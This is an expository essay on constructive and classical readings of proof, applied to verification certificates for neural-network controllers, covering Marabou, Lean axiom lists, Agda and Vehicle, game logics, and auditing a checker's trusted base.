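Someone could prefer constructive proofs for the extra information they give and still accept classical ones. The British philosopher Michael Dummett went further and argued that the meaning of a mathematical statement has to be explained through proof. People learn what a statement means from how others use it, and they show that they understand it by using it correctly. In mathematics, they can do this by recognising a proof of the statement. If its meaning were a condition that might hold without anyone being able to tell, nothing people did with the statement could show that they had grasped that condition. Dummett concluded that understanding a mathematical statement means knowing what would count as a proof of it.

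There is no limit to the ways someone might prove a statement, so an explanation of its meaning can't list them all. Dummett therefore explained meaning using only canonical proofs. A journal article usually contains what he called a demonstration, an argument that gives readers an effective way to find a canonical proof.

The logician Dag Prawitz developed a similar theory and found a gap in Dummett's version. In *Meaning approached via proofs* (2006), he argues that someone can possess a valid argument in Dummett's sense without being entitled to assert its conclusion. For instance, they might have copied the argument without being able to see that it is valid. A person with an unchecked certificate is in much the same position.

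The classical reply is that a statement can be true even if nobody can find out whether it is. Dummett gives the example of the geese that, according to legend, woke the defenders of the Capitol in Rome in 390 BC. Their number was either even or odd, but nobody recorded it. Martin-Löf (2014), in *Truth of Empirical Propositions*, accepts that this "or" statement is clearly true, although nobody can say which half is. The even-or-odd program can't settle which, because nobody knows what number to give it.

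Martin-Löf therefore applies the rule that a true "or" statement yields one of its halves only to pure mathematics. For statements about the physical world, he refers to the number that people would have found if they had counted the geese. A classical philosopher can answer that the count would have come out that way only because there was already a definite number of geese. (A proof about a plant's equations belongs to pure mathematics. A claim about the vehicle on the road is a statement about the physical world.)

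Constructivists in mathematics have to say whether truth requires an actual proof or only a possible one. If it requires an actual proof, a statement becomes true only when someone proves it, which is hard to accept. Martin-Löf (1996), in *On the meaning of logical constants*, avoids this by equating truth with the possibility of verification, so a statement can be true before anyone has proved it. But a possibility that nobody has discovered yet looks rather like the independent truth that classical mathematicians believe in. Prawitz (2012), in *Truth and proof in intuitionism*, observes that opinions differ on whether truth is a matter of knowledge, while hardly anyone doubts that proof is.

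Gödel's incompleteness theorem doesn't settle the dispute. It shows that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic and mechanically checkable proofs leaves some statement neither proved nor refuted. Classical mathematicians still hold that either the statement or its negation is true. Constructivists reply that they never used "proof" to mean a derivation in one particular system.

A recipient of a certificate doesn't have to choose between the classical and constructive readings. Classical mathematicians and constructivists can agree that the short proof about √2 follows the rules of classical logic and doesn't provide a pair of numbers. But classical mathematicians think it establishes that a pair exists, while constructivists think it establishes only that the absence of any such pair would be contradictory.

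### Which kind of proof a certificate file is

People use the word "proof" for several things, which are easier to tell apart if one starts from the *proposition*. This is the content of a claim, such as "no permitted input to the two-neuron controller gives y ≥ 1.5", and it may be true or false. Sundholm, drawing on a lecture by Martin-Löf, distinguishes three things that people call its proof:

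- The *proof-act* is the demonstration, in which somebody comes to know that the proposition is true.
- The *proof-object* is the mathematical object that the constructive clauses ask for, such as a number with the required property and the evidence for that property.
- The *proof-trace* is a record of the act that allows others to repeat it.

Martin-Löf's example is a cross-country skier. Skiing the route is the act, and the tracks in the snow are the trace, which another skier can follow to the same destination. Sundholm adds the example of a cook making a sauce. He compares proofs in mathematical journals to recipes, because readers use them to carry out the demonstration themselves.

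Piccolomini d'Aragona reports Sundholm's view that acts and traces concern what people know, but that a proof-object is a mathematical object like any other. A function doesn't show that it is the right one, so some versions of the constructive clauses require more than a function. One by van Dalen, which Sundholm quoted in 1983, defines a proof of "for all" as a method together with a verification that the method works.

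Proof notation can represent an object or an act. Gerhard Gentzen published two formats for the same system of logic in the 1930s. In the later one, every line lists the assumptions it depends on. Sundholm (2006), in *Semantic values for natural deduction derivations*, suggests that derivations in the earlier format stand for proof-objects and those in the later one are blueprints for proof-acts. A mechanical procedure can convert either format into the other, so the difference lies in what the lines mean.

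Marabou's certificate for the two-neuron controller is best described as a trace. It records a split and two lists of multipliers, and a checker that follows it repeats the decisive calculations. Since the claim is a negation, the proof-object would be a method that turns any supposed violation into a contradiction. The file contains only the data for such a method, and the rest comes from the rules for using the multipliers and the proof that they rule out a solution.

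Other files are closer to proof-objects. Lean turns the instructions people write into a *term*, which on the Curry–Howard view is notation for a proof-object. A counterexample file contains the input that makes the claim "there is a violation" true, which is the most important part of a proof-object for that claim.

A certificate doesn't have to record anything that happened. Sundholm points out that a cook can write a recipe without having made the dish. Similarly, an AI system could guess a list of multipliers, and the checker would accept them if the sums came out right.

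Martin-Löf holds that a proof, in the primary sense, is an act, and that a claim can be evident only to somebody, so none of these files is a demonstration. On this view, knowing that A is true entitles a person to affirm it, but its truth alone does not. An unread certificate therefore gives nobody the right to assert the claim, even if it is correct. The recipient acquires that right by running the checker, if they also have good reason to believe that whatever it accepts is true. Using a computer is no obstacle, since Martin-Löf holds that the rules of reasoning are the same in thought, in writing and on a machine.

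### Three separate properties

Suppliers may call a proof "constructive", "certified" or "executable", and it is easy to assume that these words mean the same thing. They refer to three different properties:

1. The proof uses only constructive logic.
2. A recipient can check the certificate without trusting its producer.
3. Someone can run the proof to obtain a controller or a number.

A proof can have any one of them without the other two.

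**Constructive logic only.** If Brouwer had proved in his head that √2 is irrational and written nothing down, his proof would have been constructive, but nobody else could have checked it. It also would not have produced a number, because the claim is a negation. Brouwer thought that only an ideal mathematician with a perfect memory could do without written records.

The short proof about √2 can be checked independently, but it isn't constructive. If it is written in Lean, Lean's core will confirm every step, but the proof uses excluded middle, so running it can't produce the pair. Lean derives excluded middle from an axiom called choice, and it can list the axioms behind any theorem. If choice is on the list, the proof isn't fully constructive, though the same claim may have another proof that is.

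Suppose a supplier's program tries one controller after another, checking each with the supplier's own verifier, until the verifier returns UNSAT. The supplier proves by contradiction that the search can't go on forever and infers that the program eventually returns a controller. The proof puts no limit on how long this takes. Bishop's school doesn't accept that inference as constructive, though a Russian school of constructivists does. If the supplier keeps the proof private and the verifier produces no certificates, the recipient has to trust the supplier.

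| Example | Constructive logic | Independent check | Running it gives a number or controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brouwer's unwritten proof | Yes | No | No |
| Short proof about √2 in Lean | No | Yes | No |
| Search with the supplier's verifier | No | No | Yes |
| Marabou's tree for the two-neuron controller | Yes | Yes | No |
| Even-or-odd proof in Lean | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Marabou's tree gets a "yes" for constructive logic because its claim is negative, so its case distinctions don't require a method for deciding which case holds. It gets a "no" in the last column because it can produce only a contradiction, and the controller existed before the proof.

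### Certificates compared with constructive proofs

Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the British research funder ARIA (Advanced Research and Invention Agency), relies on certificates. *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis V1* (2024) proposes that advanced AI systems would search for proofs of safety, and a "gatekeeper" would formally verify the certificates. Ideally, these would guarantee a limit on the probability of unsafe behaviour for every plausible starting condition. *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis V2* still includes the question of how to produce such certificates for more types of systems.

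Quinn Dougherty compared certifying algorithms with constructive proofs in a memo. After a few hours with McConnell and colleagues' paper, Dougherty saw no conceptual advance over constructive mathematics, where a proof is already a procedure for building a witness. In Dougherty's view, certifying algorithms mainly add the advice to keep the witness and write a fast checker for it. The remaining difference is one of emphasis, since a certificate concerns one input and its output, whereas people who work in Lean or Coq (another proof assistant) often prove something about every input of a type. They can also prove statements about a single input, so Dougherty expects the choice to depend on which tools turn out to be easier to use.

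Two-colouring supports this view. On the constructive reading, a proof that every graph has either a two-colouring or an odd cycle is a method that takes any graph and returns one or the other, with a label showing which. A certifying program for two-colouring does the same.

But the theorem covers every graph, and its proof has to show that the method always finishes and always finds a witness. A user who checks one odd cycle doesn't need those guarantees, or any proof about the program that found the cycle.

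This difference matters in practice when the producer is a large AI model. Nobody knows how to prove a general theorem that such a model always finds a correct proof, but a checker can still confirm each proof it does find. ARIA's plan requires this kind of checking, which works equally well for a model that usually fails.

The disadvantage is that a certificate gives no assurance about the next case. A constructive proof of the two-colouring theorem guarantees a witness for every graph, but a program that has certified a thousand answers may return nothing useful for the next graph. As Dougherty notes, a certificate doesn't even establish which program produced the answer.

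Whether a proof covers one case or a whole class also depends on what counts as a case. Marabou's file covers one network but every permitted input, and the KeYmaera X braking proof covers one set of equations but every car that fits them.

In practice, a certificate is often combined with a general proof that its checker is sound. This soundness theorem establishes that whenever the checker accepts a certificate for a claim, the claim holds. An accepted certificate then proves one particular claim. Both the theorem and the certificate may use classical logic, as the Lean proof about √2 does, so even a valid certificate for the claim that some object exists may leave the recipient with no method for finding that object.

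## Where the two readings differ for a controller

The certificate for the two-neuron controller shows that no permitted input gives a command of at least 1.5. This claim contains no "or" and no "there is", which a constructive proof would have to back with a specific choice or number, so one would expect the classical and constructive readings to agree on it. But its proof has one branch for z2 ≤ 0 and one for z2 ≥ 0, and constructive mathematics doesn't grant that every real number falls into one of them.

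### A case split without a method

On the constructive reading, a real number is a method for approximating it by fractions to any requested accuracy. A proof of "z ≤ 0 or z ≥ 0" for all real numbers would have to provide a program that uses these fractions to find an inequality that holds, and no program can do this reliably. Suppose a program reads the approximations 0, 0, 0 and so on, the nth accurate to within 10⁻ⁿ, and answers "z ≥ 0" after the nth. The number −10⁻ⁿ⁻¹, for which this answer is wrong, could have produced the same n approximations. The answer "z ≤ 0" fails in the same way for a small positive number.

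If the inputs are fractions stored in a computer, the sign of z2 is obvious. The difficulty arises only because the certificate covers all real inputs. Constructive mathematics does grant something weaker, which is that the two cases can't both fail:

1. Suppose that neither z2 ≤ 0 nor z2 ≥ 0 holds.
2. If z2 were negative, z2 ≤ 0 would hold, which contradicts step 1. So z2 is not negative.
3. In constructive analysis "z2 ≥ 0" means the same as "z2 is not negative". So z2 ≥ 0 holds, which also contradicts step 1.

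This is enough for the certificate. If some permitted input gave y ≥ 1.5, the sum for the inactive branch would rule out z2 ≤ 0, and the sum for the active branch would rule out z2 ≥ 0. At least one of these inequalities must hold, so no permitted input gives y ≥ 1.5.

Constructively, "y is not 1.5 or more" is slightly weaker than "y is less than 1.5", because "less than" requires a definite distance between the two numbers and a proof by contradiction doesn't provide one. Here the certificate's margin supplies it. The same multipliers prove every limit above 1, so they also prove that y is at most 1.2, which is 0.3 below 1.5. A certificate that only just reached its limit would not establish such a distance.

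The proof by bound propagation doesn't need the detour. It rests on the inequality ReLU(z2) ≤ (z2 + 1)/2. ReLU(z2) is the larger of z2 and 0, and a maximum is at most c exactly when both of its arguments are, so the inequality can be proved without determining which argument is larger. It is enough that z2 ≤ (z2 + 1)/2 and 0 ≤ (z2 + 1)/2, which follow from z2 ≤ 1 and z2 ≥ −1 respectively.

Desmartin and colleagues call their version of the Farkas lemma "constructive" because it gives either a solution or a list of multipliers that rules one out, and the Simplex algorithm finds the multipliers. The word is accurate if the coefficients are fractions, as a network's stored weights are, but not for arbitrary real coefficients. For example, the constraints x = 0 and x ≥ a have a solution if a ≤ 0 and multipliers that rule one out if a > 0. If a is known only through approximations, a method that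 always returned one or the other would have to decide whether a is positive, which approximations can't always determine.

### What carries over from classical proofs

Kurt Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen found a general form of this argument in 1933. Their translation replaces "A or B" with "A and B do not both fail", and "there is an x with P(x)" with "P does not fail for every x". It also puts "not not" in front of basic statements, such as equations. If classical arithmetic proves a claim, constructive arithmetic proves the translated claim. If a claim about whole numbers contains neither "or" nor "there is", its translation is constructively equivalent to the original, so any such claim with a classical proof also has a constructive one.

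In 1978 the American logician Harvey Friedman extended the result to existence claims of the form "for every n there is an m with R(n, m)", where n and m are whole numbers and a program can test R. In outline, his proof first uses the translation to turn a classical proof into a constructive proof that if no m works, a contradiction follows. The constructive proof hardly uses what a contradiction is, so one can replace "a contradiction" throughout with the statement E, "there is an m with R(n, m)". The proof then shows that E holds if E follows from E, which it trivially does.

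The corresponding method can simply test m = 0, 1, 2 and so on until R holds. This is relevant to controllers whose states and commands are fractions. If a formula can test whether a command is safe in a given state, and someone has proved in classical arithmetic that every state has a safe command, a search will find one. The search may still take far too long for a car that must act within a tenth of a second.

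These results are weaker for claims about real numbers. A program can't test "x ≥ 0" from approximations, and it can't search the real numbers by listing them all. Classical proofs in analysis may also use the axiom of choice, and the translation of that axiom generally has no constructive proof. So even for a negative conclusion, a recipient can't assume that a classical proof from analysis has a constructive counterpart.

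The two readings also differ in practice, because KeYmaera X relies on a decision procedure for the classical real numbers. According to *Constructive Hybrid Games* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2020), it is an open problem whether any such procedure exists for constructive real arithmetic, so people prove inequalities in that arithmetic by hand.

### Actions, times and functions

The two readings differ when a claim about a controller asserts that something exists. Suppose an obstacle lies p metres to the right of a car's path, with negative p meaning to the left. Passing on the left is safe if p ≥ 0, and passing on the right is safe if p ≤ 0. Classically, every p satisfies at least one of these conditions, so a safe action always exists. This proof doesn't help a car that has only measurements of p, because choosing a side means deciding the sign of a real number.

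A claim that a system reaches its goal can omit how long it takes. The usual argument for a Lyapunov function V shows that V eventually drops below any positive level, but it doesn't give a time. In 1949 Ernst Specker constructed an increasing, bounded sequence of fractions that a program can list but whose limit no program can compute. So no program can compute how far along the sequence one has to go to get within a given distance of the limit. Negating the terms gives a sequence that falls towards its limit at a rate no program can compute.

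An arrival time can be calculated if the certificate states how fast V decreases. For the vehicle without disturbances, each step reduces V(x) = x² to a quarter of its value. Starting from x = 1, V is below 0.0001 after seven steps, so the vehicle is within 0.01 metres of the centre. A recipient who needs an arrival time therefore needs a stated rate, which "V decreases everywhere" does not provide.

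*Converse theorems* prove that a Lyapunov function exists for every stable system in some broad class. A typical proof defines V(x) as a sum over the system's whole future, such as the sum of the squared distance from the target at each step. For the vehicle this sum is x² + x²/4 + x²/16 + …, which equals 4x²/3. Nobody has such a formula for most controllers containing a neural network, so the theorem doesn't give the recipient a function that a verifier could check.

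The converse theorem also doesn't show engineers where to look for a Lyapunov function. Amir Ali Ahmadi, Miroslav Krstić and Pablo Parrilo showed in 2011 that the system ẋ = −x + x·y, ẏ = −y settles at its target from every starting state but has no polynomial Lyapunov function. A search through polynomials would never find one, although the theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists.

### When the network is the witness

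Training produces a particular network f before anyone proves anything, so a verifier checks whether the action f(x) is safe in every state x, rather than whether every state has a safe action. This replaces "for every x there is a u" with "for every x", because f supplies u. The new claim is that no state exists in which the network acts unsafely, and for claims of this kind a classical proof usually establishes as much as a constructive one.

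Someone who accepts the certificate also has the method, which is the network file, even though the training process was unreliable and nobody understands how the network chooses its actions. The same is true of learned barrier and Lyapunov functions.

So for a network checked against a control envelope, the philosophical dispute has little practical effect. It matters more for parts of the system that rely on an existence claim during operation:

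- With a control barrier function, a program has to find a suitable command at every step.
- A run-time monitor needs a fallback. Full braking is an explicit one, while "some safe steering choice exists" is not.
- A planner may have to find a route that a theorem says is there.

In each case the recipient should ask which program finds the object, whether someone has proved that it always succeeds, and how long it takes. An existence theorem still has some use before training, because if no safe action exists in some state, no training will produce a network that meets the specification there.

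### Passing on the left or the right

The obstacle example shows that there may be no method for finding a correct answer even though one always exists. A program that returns "left" or "right" must stop after reading finitely many approximations of p. Every offset close enough to p could have produced the same approximations, so the program can give all of them the same answer. If the answer depends only on p, it can't change as p moves gradually from −3 to 3. But the car has to pass on the right at −3 and on the left at 3.

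The same reasoning applies to functions that return numbers. If a program can compute a function from approximations of its input, the function is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the input changes the output as little as one likes. Brouwer held that every function on a closed interval is continuous. Bishop didn't adopt this as a principle, but his methods don't produce a function that is defined on all real numbers and has a jump.

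A tolerance solves the problem if the safe regions overlap. Suppose passing on the left is safe whenever p ≥ −0.2, and passing on the right is safe whenever p ≤ 0.2. The program computes a fraction q within 0.1 of p. If q ≥ 0, it chooses left, which is safe because p is at least −0.1. Otherwise it chooses right, which is safe because p is less than 0.1. Bohrer and Platzer explain that, in general, no program can compare two real numbers f and g exactly, but a program can always establish either f > g or f < g + ε for any positive ε.

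Both left and right are safe near 0, so the program may go left on one occasion and right on another for the same p, depending on q. This doesn't conflict with the argument about jumps, which assumed that the answer depends only on p. But the envelope must leave room for this variation. The braking rule does, because it allows full braking in every state of its invariant, so a program can brake whenever it can't confirm that there is enough spare distance to coast.

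The physical version of the problem is harder to avoid. In *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport (1984) argues that no device can guarantee to make a discrete decision within a fixed time if its input varies continuously. The name comes from the story of an ass that starves halfway between two bales of hay. Suppose the bales are at 0 and 1 and the ass starts at x. If it starts at either bale, it stays there. If its position after t seconds depends continuously on x, some starting points must leave it strictly between the bales at that time, however large t is.

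Lamport considers two ways the ass might avoid indecision. It could take some third action whenever it can't decide, but then it has to decide whether it can decide. Random vibrations could push it to one side, but they are just as likely to hold it in the middle. Neither affects the argument, which relies only on continuity.

Lamport also applies the principle to a driver approaching a tree in the middle of the road. If the driver can't stop and must choose a side in time, they will hit the tree from some starting conditions. A driver who can stop can always avoid it, but may sit in front of it for an arbitrarily long time. In practice such a long wait is very unlikely, much less likely than a collision would be without stopping.

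A ReLU network trained to output a steering angle is continuous. Suppose it steers a car that can't stop, and the car's sideways position when it reaches the tree depends continuously on where it starts. If the car passes on the left from some starting positions and on the right from others, then it hits the tree from some position in between. A claim that the car is safe from all these positions is therefore false, and retraining can't make it true while these conditions hold. Lamport shows that an aircraft that has to pass a balloon without stopping faces the same problem even if it can climb or dive, provided that when it starts far enough off in any direction, it passes the balloon on that side.

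If a network scores "left" and "right" and the car takes the action with the higher score, the car's action can jump from one to the other. A verifier can prove such a controller safe in a mathematical model. On board, the program compares two stored numbers and always gets an answer. But the sensor's electronics must first convert a continuous voltage into a stored number, and Lamport names this conversion as one of the places where a decision can remain open. A tolerance in the software doesn't help, because the difficulty is in reaching any decision at all. In well-designed circuits, the probability that the decision is still open falls exponentially with time, so engineers can make it negligible by waiting a little longer. That probability is part of the evidence about the hardware, not the theorem about the network.

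### Proofs that play a game

In a constructive game logic, the proof supplies the controller's choices. A *hybrid game* adds a second player to the hybrid programs of differential dynamic logic. The two players are Angel, who makes the choices that the engineer controls, and Demon, who makes the rest, such as how long the plant moves before the next decision. The formula ⟨α⟩P means that Angel can play the game α so that P holds at the end, whatever Demon does.

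*Differential Game Logic* (2014) introduced a classical logic for these games, in which a formula is true if a winning strategy exists, even if no computer could carry it out. *Constructive Game Logic* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2020) developed a constructive version for games with discrete moves, where a proof corresponds to a strategy that a program can follow. *Constructive Hybrid Games* extended it to continuous motion.

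In this logic, Angel must compute every choice, but Demon may pick any real number, even an uncomputable one, because a controller's opponent is usually a physical environment. While Demon moves, Angel's program only monitors whether Demon follows the rules, for example whether the next decision comes within the promised time. A proof can therefore be the basis for both control code and monitoring code.

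The main example is a car that starts at rest at position 0 and has to stop at a goal g. In each round, Angel picks an acceleration between −B and A, and Demon then lets the car move for between T/2 and T seconds. (Without the lower limit, Demon could win by shrinking the intervals so quickly that their total never passes a certain time.) A car could satisfy a claim about safety alone by never moving, or a claim about reaching the goal alone by accelerating all the way. Bohrer and Platzer therefore prove that a single strategy keeps the car from ever passing g and brings it to rest exactly at g.

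This has a constructive proof even though no program can decide whether the car is before, at or past the goal. The proof avoids the comparison by using minimums and maximums, which a program can compute to any accuracy without knowing which of the two numbers is smaller. A strategy that does need a comparison must use a tolerance ε, which weakens the claim to stopping somewhere between g − ε and g. This loses little, because no real car stops at an exact point.

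In this logic, if "P or Q" has a proof in a particular state, then at least one of P and Q has a proof in that state, though which one can vary between states. For instance, "x < 1 or x > 0" holds for every x, but neither half holds for every x. The two halves overlap between 0 and 1, so a program can always find one that holds.

*Refining Constructive Hybrid Games* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2020) shows how to turn a game and its winning strategy into an ordinary hybrid program with no second player. In its example, Demon pushes or pulls a cart from the left, and Angel does the same from the right, trying to keep the cart still. Angel wins by always choosing the opposite force. Replacing Angel's free choice with this rule gives a system that existing tools could in principle handle. The conversion needs the strategy because games can express more than systems can.

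It is less clear how much running code has come from such proofs. *Constructive Hybrid Games* proves that every proof has a corresponding program, but Bohrer and Platzer did this on paper, in large part because proof assistants such as Coq reject some of the definitions involved. At that time, tools could produce monitors with a proof covering the compiled code for systems, but not yet for games. In *Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bohrer and Platzer (2021) then presented Kaisar, a language and checker in which a user writes the strategy as a program and adds its proof as annotations. They used it on driving problems in one and two dimensions and refer to Bohrer's thesis for a tool that generates code from Kaisar proofs. A project summary, *Constructive Hybrid Games in Game Logic*, also mentions verification tools extended to games but gives no measurements.

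The better documented executables come from classical proofs. *VeriPhy*, by Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, generates them from models proved safe in differential dynamic logic, with proofs that the safety results survive every step of the conversion. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) used a verified monitor to make a simulated robot follow waypoints, with proofs that reach down to the machine code. Classical logic is sufficient here because the monitor has a formula to evaluate and a fallback already specified in the model. A constructive proof becomes useful when nobody has specified a fallback and the program has to get it from the proof.

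### The axioms behind a Lean theorem

A recipient can often tell which reading an artefact supports by inspecting it. In Lean, `#print axioms` followed by a theorem's name lists every axiom the proof uses, including those from libraries.

| Entry in the list | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `propext`, `Quot.sound` | Standard axioms about when two things are equal. They don't introduce excluded middle by themselves. |
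| `Classical.choice` | The proof is classical somewhere, perhaps only in a library lemma. |
| An axiom about compiled code, such as `Lean.ofReduceBool` | Lean ran a compiled program and accepted its answer, so the result depends on the compiler. The name varies between versions. |
| `sorryAx` | Someone left a gap, so the proof is unfinished. |
| Any other name | Somebody added an assumption, which may be the verdict of an outside verifier. |

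Most theorems about real numbers in Lean's standard mathematical library depend on `Classical.choice`, so the recipient can learn little from its presence alone. It is rarely a reason for concern when the claim is that no input violates a bound. If the claim is that a safe action exists, the recipient should look for a separate definition that computes the action.

A proof that avoids `Classical.choice` may still not provide a runnable method. Lean separates propositions from data, and an ordinary "there is" statement is a proposition, so a program can't extract the object from its proof. The even-or-odd proof yields a usable k only if its author states it as a function that returns both k and the evidence. Lean also rejects a definition it can't compile, unless the author has marked the definition or the section around it as `noncomputable`. Searching the files for that word is a quick way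 to find a "controller" that may have a mathematical definition but no runnable code.

An imported verdict may not appear in the list. Suppose a theorem reads "if the network's output is at most 1 on this region, the vehicle is safe". The condition is part of the statement, so Lean doesn't list it as an axiom, and the proof can be valid even if the condition is false. The recipient has to read the theorem's assumptions and look for a proof of each one.

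### A solver's verdict inside Agda

A constructive proof assistant can also contain a verdict without a proof. Programmers use one such assistant, Agda, which is based on Martin-Löf's type theory. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues combine Agda with the Marabou verifier through a language, also called Vehicle, in which an engineer writes the network's specification once.

Their example is a car on a straight road that is 6 units wide, with a crosswind. The claim is that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed never changes by more than 1 per unit of time and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25. The controller sees the current sensor reading c and the previous one p, and returns a change in sideways velocity u. An Agda proof, by induction over the sequence of observations, shows that the car stays on the road with any controller that meets this condition:

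if c and p both lie between −3.25 and 3.25, then −1.25 < u + 2·c − p < 1.25.

A safe controller exists, since the rule u = p − 2·c makes the middle expression 0. To check whether a particular trained network with three layers also meets the condition, Vehicle turns the condition into two queries for Marabou, one for each side of the inequality. It also converts the units, because the network receives readings scaled from the range −4 to 4 to the range 0 to 1, so a reading of 3.25 becomes 0.90625. If Marabou finds no solution to either query, the network meets the condition.

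Vehicle then exports the result to Agda as follows:

1. The Agda file declares the network as a *postulate*, a name with a type and no definition.
2. The file states the condition as a property of that network. Where the proof should be, it contains a macro, an instruction that Agda carries out while checking the file.
3. The macro asks Vehicle whether the condition holds.
4. Vehicle looks up Marabou's stored verdict and confirms, using hashes (short fingerprints of files), that the network file hasn't changed since the verification.
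5. If the hashes match and the verdict was positive, Agda accepts the condition.

Marabou doesn't run again, which keeps Agda fast enough for interactive work. If someone retrains the network, the hash no longer matches and the Agda proof fails. But the hash only identifies the file and isn't evidence that Marabou's verdict was correct. Agda receives no list of multipliers or other proof of the verdict, so, as Daggitt and colleagues state, it has to rely on Vehicle's assertion. They have proved in Agda that Vehicle translates specifications correctly for training and for Marabou, but they haven't proved this for the export to Agda.

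On the constructive reading, the theorem is incomplete. The induction turns a proof of the network's condition into a proof about the car, but nobody has supplied the proof of the network's condition. Agda also can't run the controller, because a postulate has no definition to evaluate. That hardly matters here, since the network file contains the working controller and the theorem only asserts that the car stays on the road. The missing proof matters on both readings, because a classical mathematician has no more evidence for Marabou's verdict than a constructivist does.

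A recipient can find the gap by searching the Agda files for postulates and for macros that call outside programs. Agda's safe mode, which forbids postulates, would reject the exported file. Daggitt and colleagues are exploring replacing the hashes with certificates like those that Desmartin and colleagues check in Imandra. Vehicle would pass these certificates to the proof assistant, which would check them itself.

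## What must be trusted when the checker accepts

If a proof assistant checks a certificate, the recipient no longer has to trust the verifier that found it. But the recipient still has to trust the proof assistant, the translation that produced its copy of the network, and the person or program that wrote the formula it proves. These are part of the *trusted base*, which is everything that has to be correct for the checker's acceptance to imply the claim.

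### Why the checker should be small

The mathematician N. G. de Bruijn started the Automath project in 1967 so that a computer could check mathematical proofs. The principle behind it, now called the *de Bruijn criterion*, is that a proof assistant may find a proof by any method but must write it out in a form that a small, independent program can check. The part of a proof assistant that checks proofs is its *kernel*.

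In 1997 George Necula applied a similar idea to programs from strangers and called it *proof-carrying code*. The recipient publishes a safety policy, such as "the program never reads memory outside its own area". When a program arrives, the recipient's software computes from it a formula that, if true, means the program obeys the policy. The producer has to supply a proof of that formula, which a small checker confirms. If someone alters the program on the way, the recipient's software computes the formula from the altered version, so the checker accepts the proof only if the altered program still obeys the policy.

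In Necula's scheme, the recipient derives the formula from the program that will run, but the Imandra checker gets its equations from Marabou, the verifier whose answer it checks. If Marabou translates the network wrongly, the checker can correctly accept a valid proof about a different network. Relying on the result therefore requires trusting Marabou's translation, but not its search.

Robert Pollack's *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998) separates the question of whether a file is a derivation in a stated formal system from the question of whether the derived formula means what people take it to mean. A program can check only the first, and anyone who distrusts the program can write another.

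### How to list the trusted base

A recipient can identify what must be trusted by starting from the supplier's claim and working backwards through the components it depends on. A component must be trusted if an error in it could allow the checker to accept a false claim.

1. **Statement and definitions.** Read the theorem and every definition it depends on. If someone typed 15 instead of 1.5 as the limit for the two-neuron controller, the checker would confirm a bound that is true and useless.
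2. **Axioms.** Print the list with the proof assistant's own command and read each entry. A single false axiom can make every claim provable.
3. **Kernel.** Note its name and version, and look up the bugs its developers have published.
4. **Checker code.** Find out whether the soundness theorem is about the program that ran or about a mathematical description of it.
5. **Parser and exporter.** Find out which programs turned the trained network into the object in the theorem. Suppose the controller's file adds a constant 1 to the output and the parser ignores it. The checker confirms that y stays below 1.5, but the real controller returns 2 at the corner (0, 1).
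6. **Compiler and run-time system.** These turn the checker's source code into a running program, and a bug in them can undo what someone proved about the source.
7. **Hardware.** A memory error could turn "reject" into "accept". Repeating the check on a different machine deals with most of this risk.

Relying on the checker's acceptance does not require trusting the training process, the proof search or the graphics cards that ran the search.

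Item 5 is harder than it looks because the file format, ONNX, has no formal semantics, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out. When they consulted its documentation in 2024, it explained the convolution operator, which most image networks use, in a single sentence and referred readers to other software for details of several other operators. Two programs can therefore read the same file differently without either being clearly wrong. A working group has started on a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems.

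### Four systems audited

Two of the systems below certify *robustness*, which means that no input within a distance ε of a given one is classified differently. They use a *Lipschitz constant* L, which limits how fast the gap between two of the network's scores can change as the input moves. If the highest score leads another by 2 and L is 4, moving the input by 0.3 changes the gap by at most 1.2, so the order of these two scores stays the same. The certifier repeats this comparison for each of the remaining classes.

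*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) presents a certifier written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) extends the method to networks whose arithmetic rounds, and proves the theory in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq.

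| System | What "verified" covers | What the proof assumes | What else has to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imandra checker (Desmartin and colleagues) | If it accepts, no real numbers satisfy the equations, bounds and ReLU conditions it received | The query is well formed | Marabou's translation of the network, the file reader, Imandra |
| Dafny certifier (Tobler and colleagues) | If it certifies an output, no input within ε changes the class, for a ReLU network without biases and without rounding | The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and two facts about matrix norms | The code that reads the network, Dafny with its solver and compiler |
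| Rocq theory (Murray) | The mathematics of the check, including rounding in the network | Ten axioms about matrix norms and six from Rocq's library | Rocq's kernel and about 2,000 lines of unverified Python |
| MNIST replays (*TorchLean*) | The rules for computing bounds, where Lean has proofs of them | The arithmetic behaves as those proofs require | Run-time floating point, the Python export step, Lean's compiler |

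**Imandra.** "Well formed" means roughly that the lists of equations and bounds fit together. Marabou writes its multipliers in a different form from the one the verified core uses, so the certificate must also be converted. Desmartin and colleagues justify that conversion with a proof on paper rather than in Imandra. A mistake in the conversion would probably do little harm, since the core would reject multipliers that don't add up. A mistake in the file reader could do more. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a version in which the checker rebuilds the proof tree from a JSON file, a common text format. If the reader misread a bound, the checker could accept a valid proof about a different problem.

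**Dafny.** The proof by Tobler and colleagues assumes three textbook facts. One is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. The other two concern the *operator norm*, which measures how far a matrix can stretch a vector. Tobler and colleagues also describe the square root and the operator norm to Dafny only by their properties, without defining them, so a strict auditor would count the existence of these functions as assumptions too. Dafny doesn't follow the de Bruijn criterion, because it turns a program and its annotations into logical formulas and relies on a large automated solver to prove them. In return, the proof covers the source code of the certifying program.

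**Rocq.** Murray's kernel is smaller, but his theorem covers the mathematics, not the separate Python program that produced the experimental results. He compared the program's real-number part with the Dafny certifier, and the outputs matched exactly on three image models. He relies on careful auditing for the new part, which handles rounding, and leaves generating the program from the Rocq proof to future work. If a supplier calls a certificate from this program "verified in Rocq", the recipient should ask whether they mean the mathematics or the program.

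**Lean.** *TorchLean* labels its six MNIST results "Lean-verified". The replays used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so Lean's kernel has not checked a proof that the outputs stay within the limits in these six cases. *TorchLean* lists this arithmetic as an assumption.

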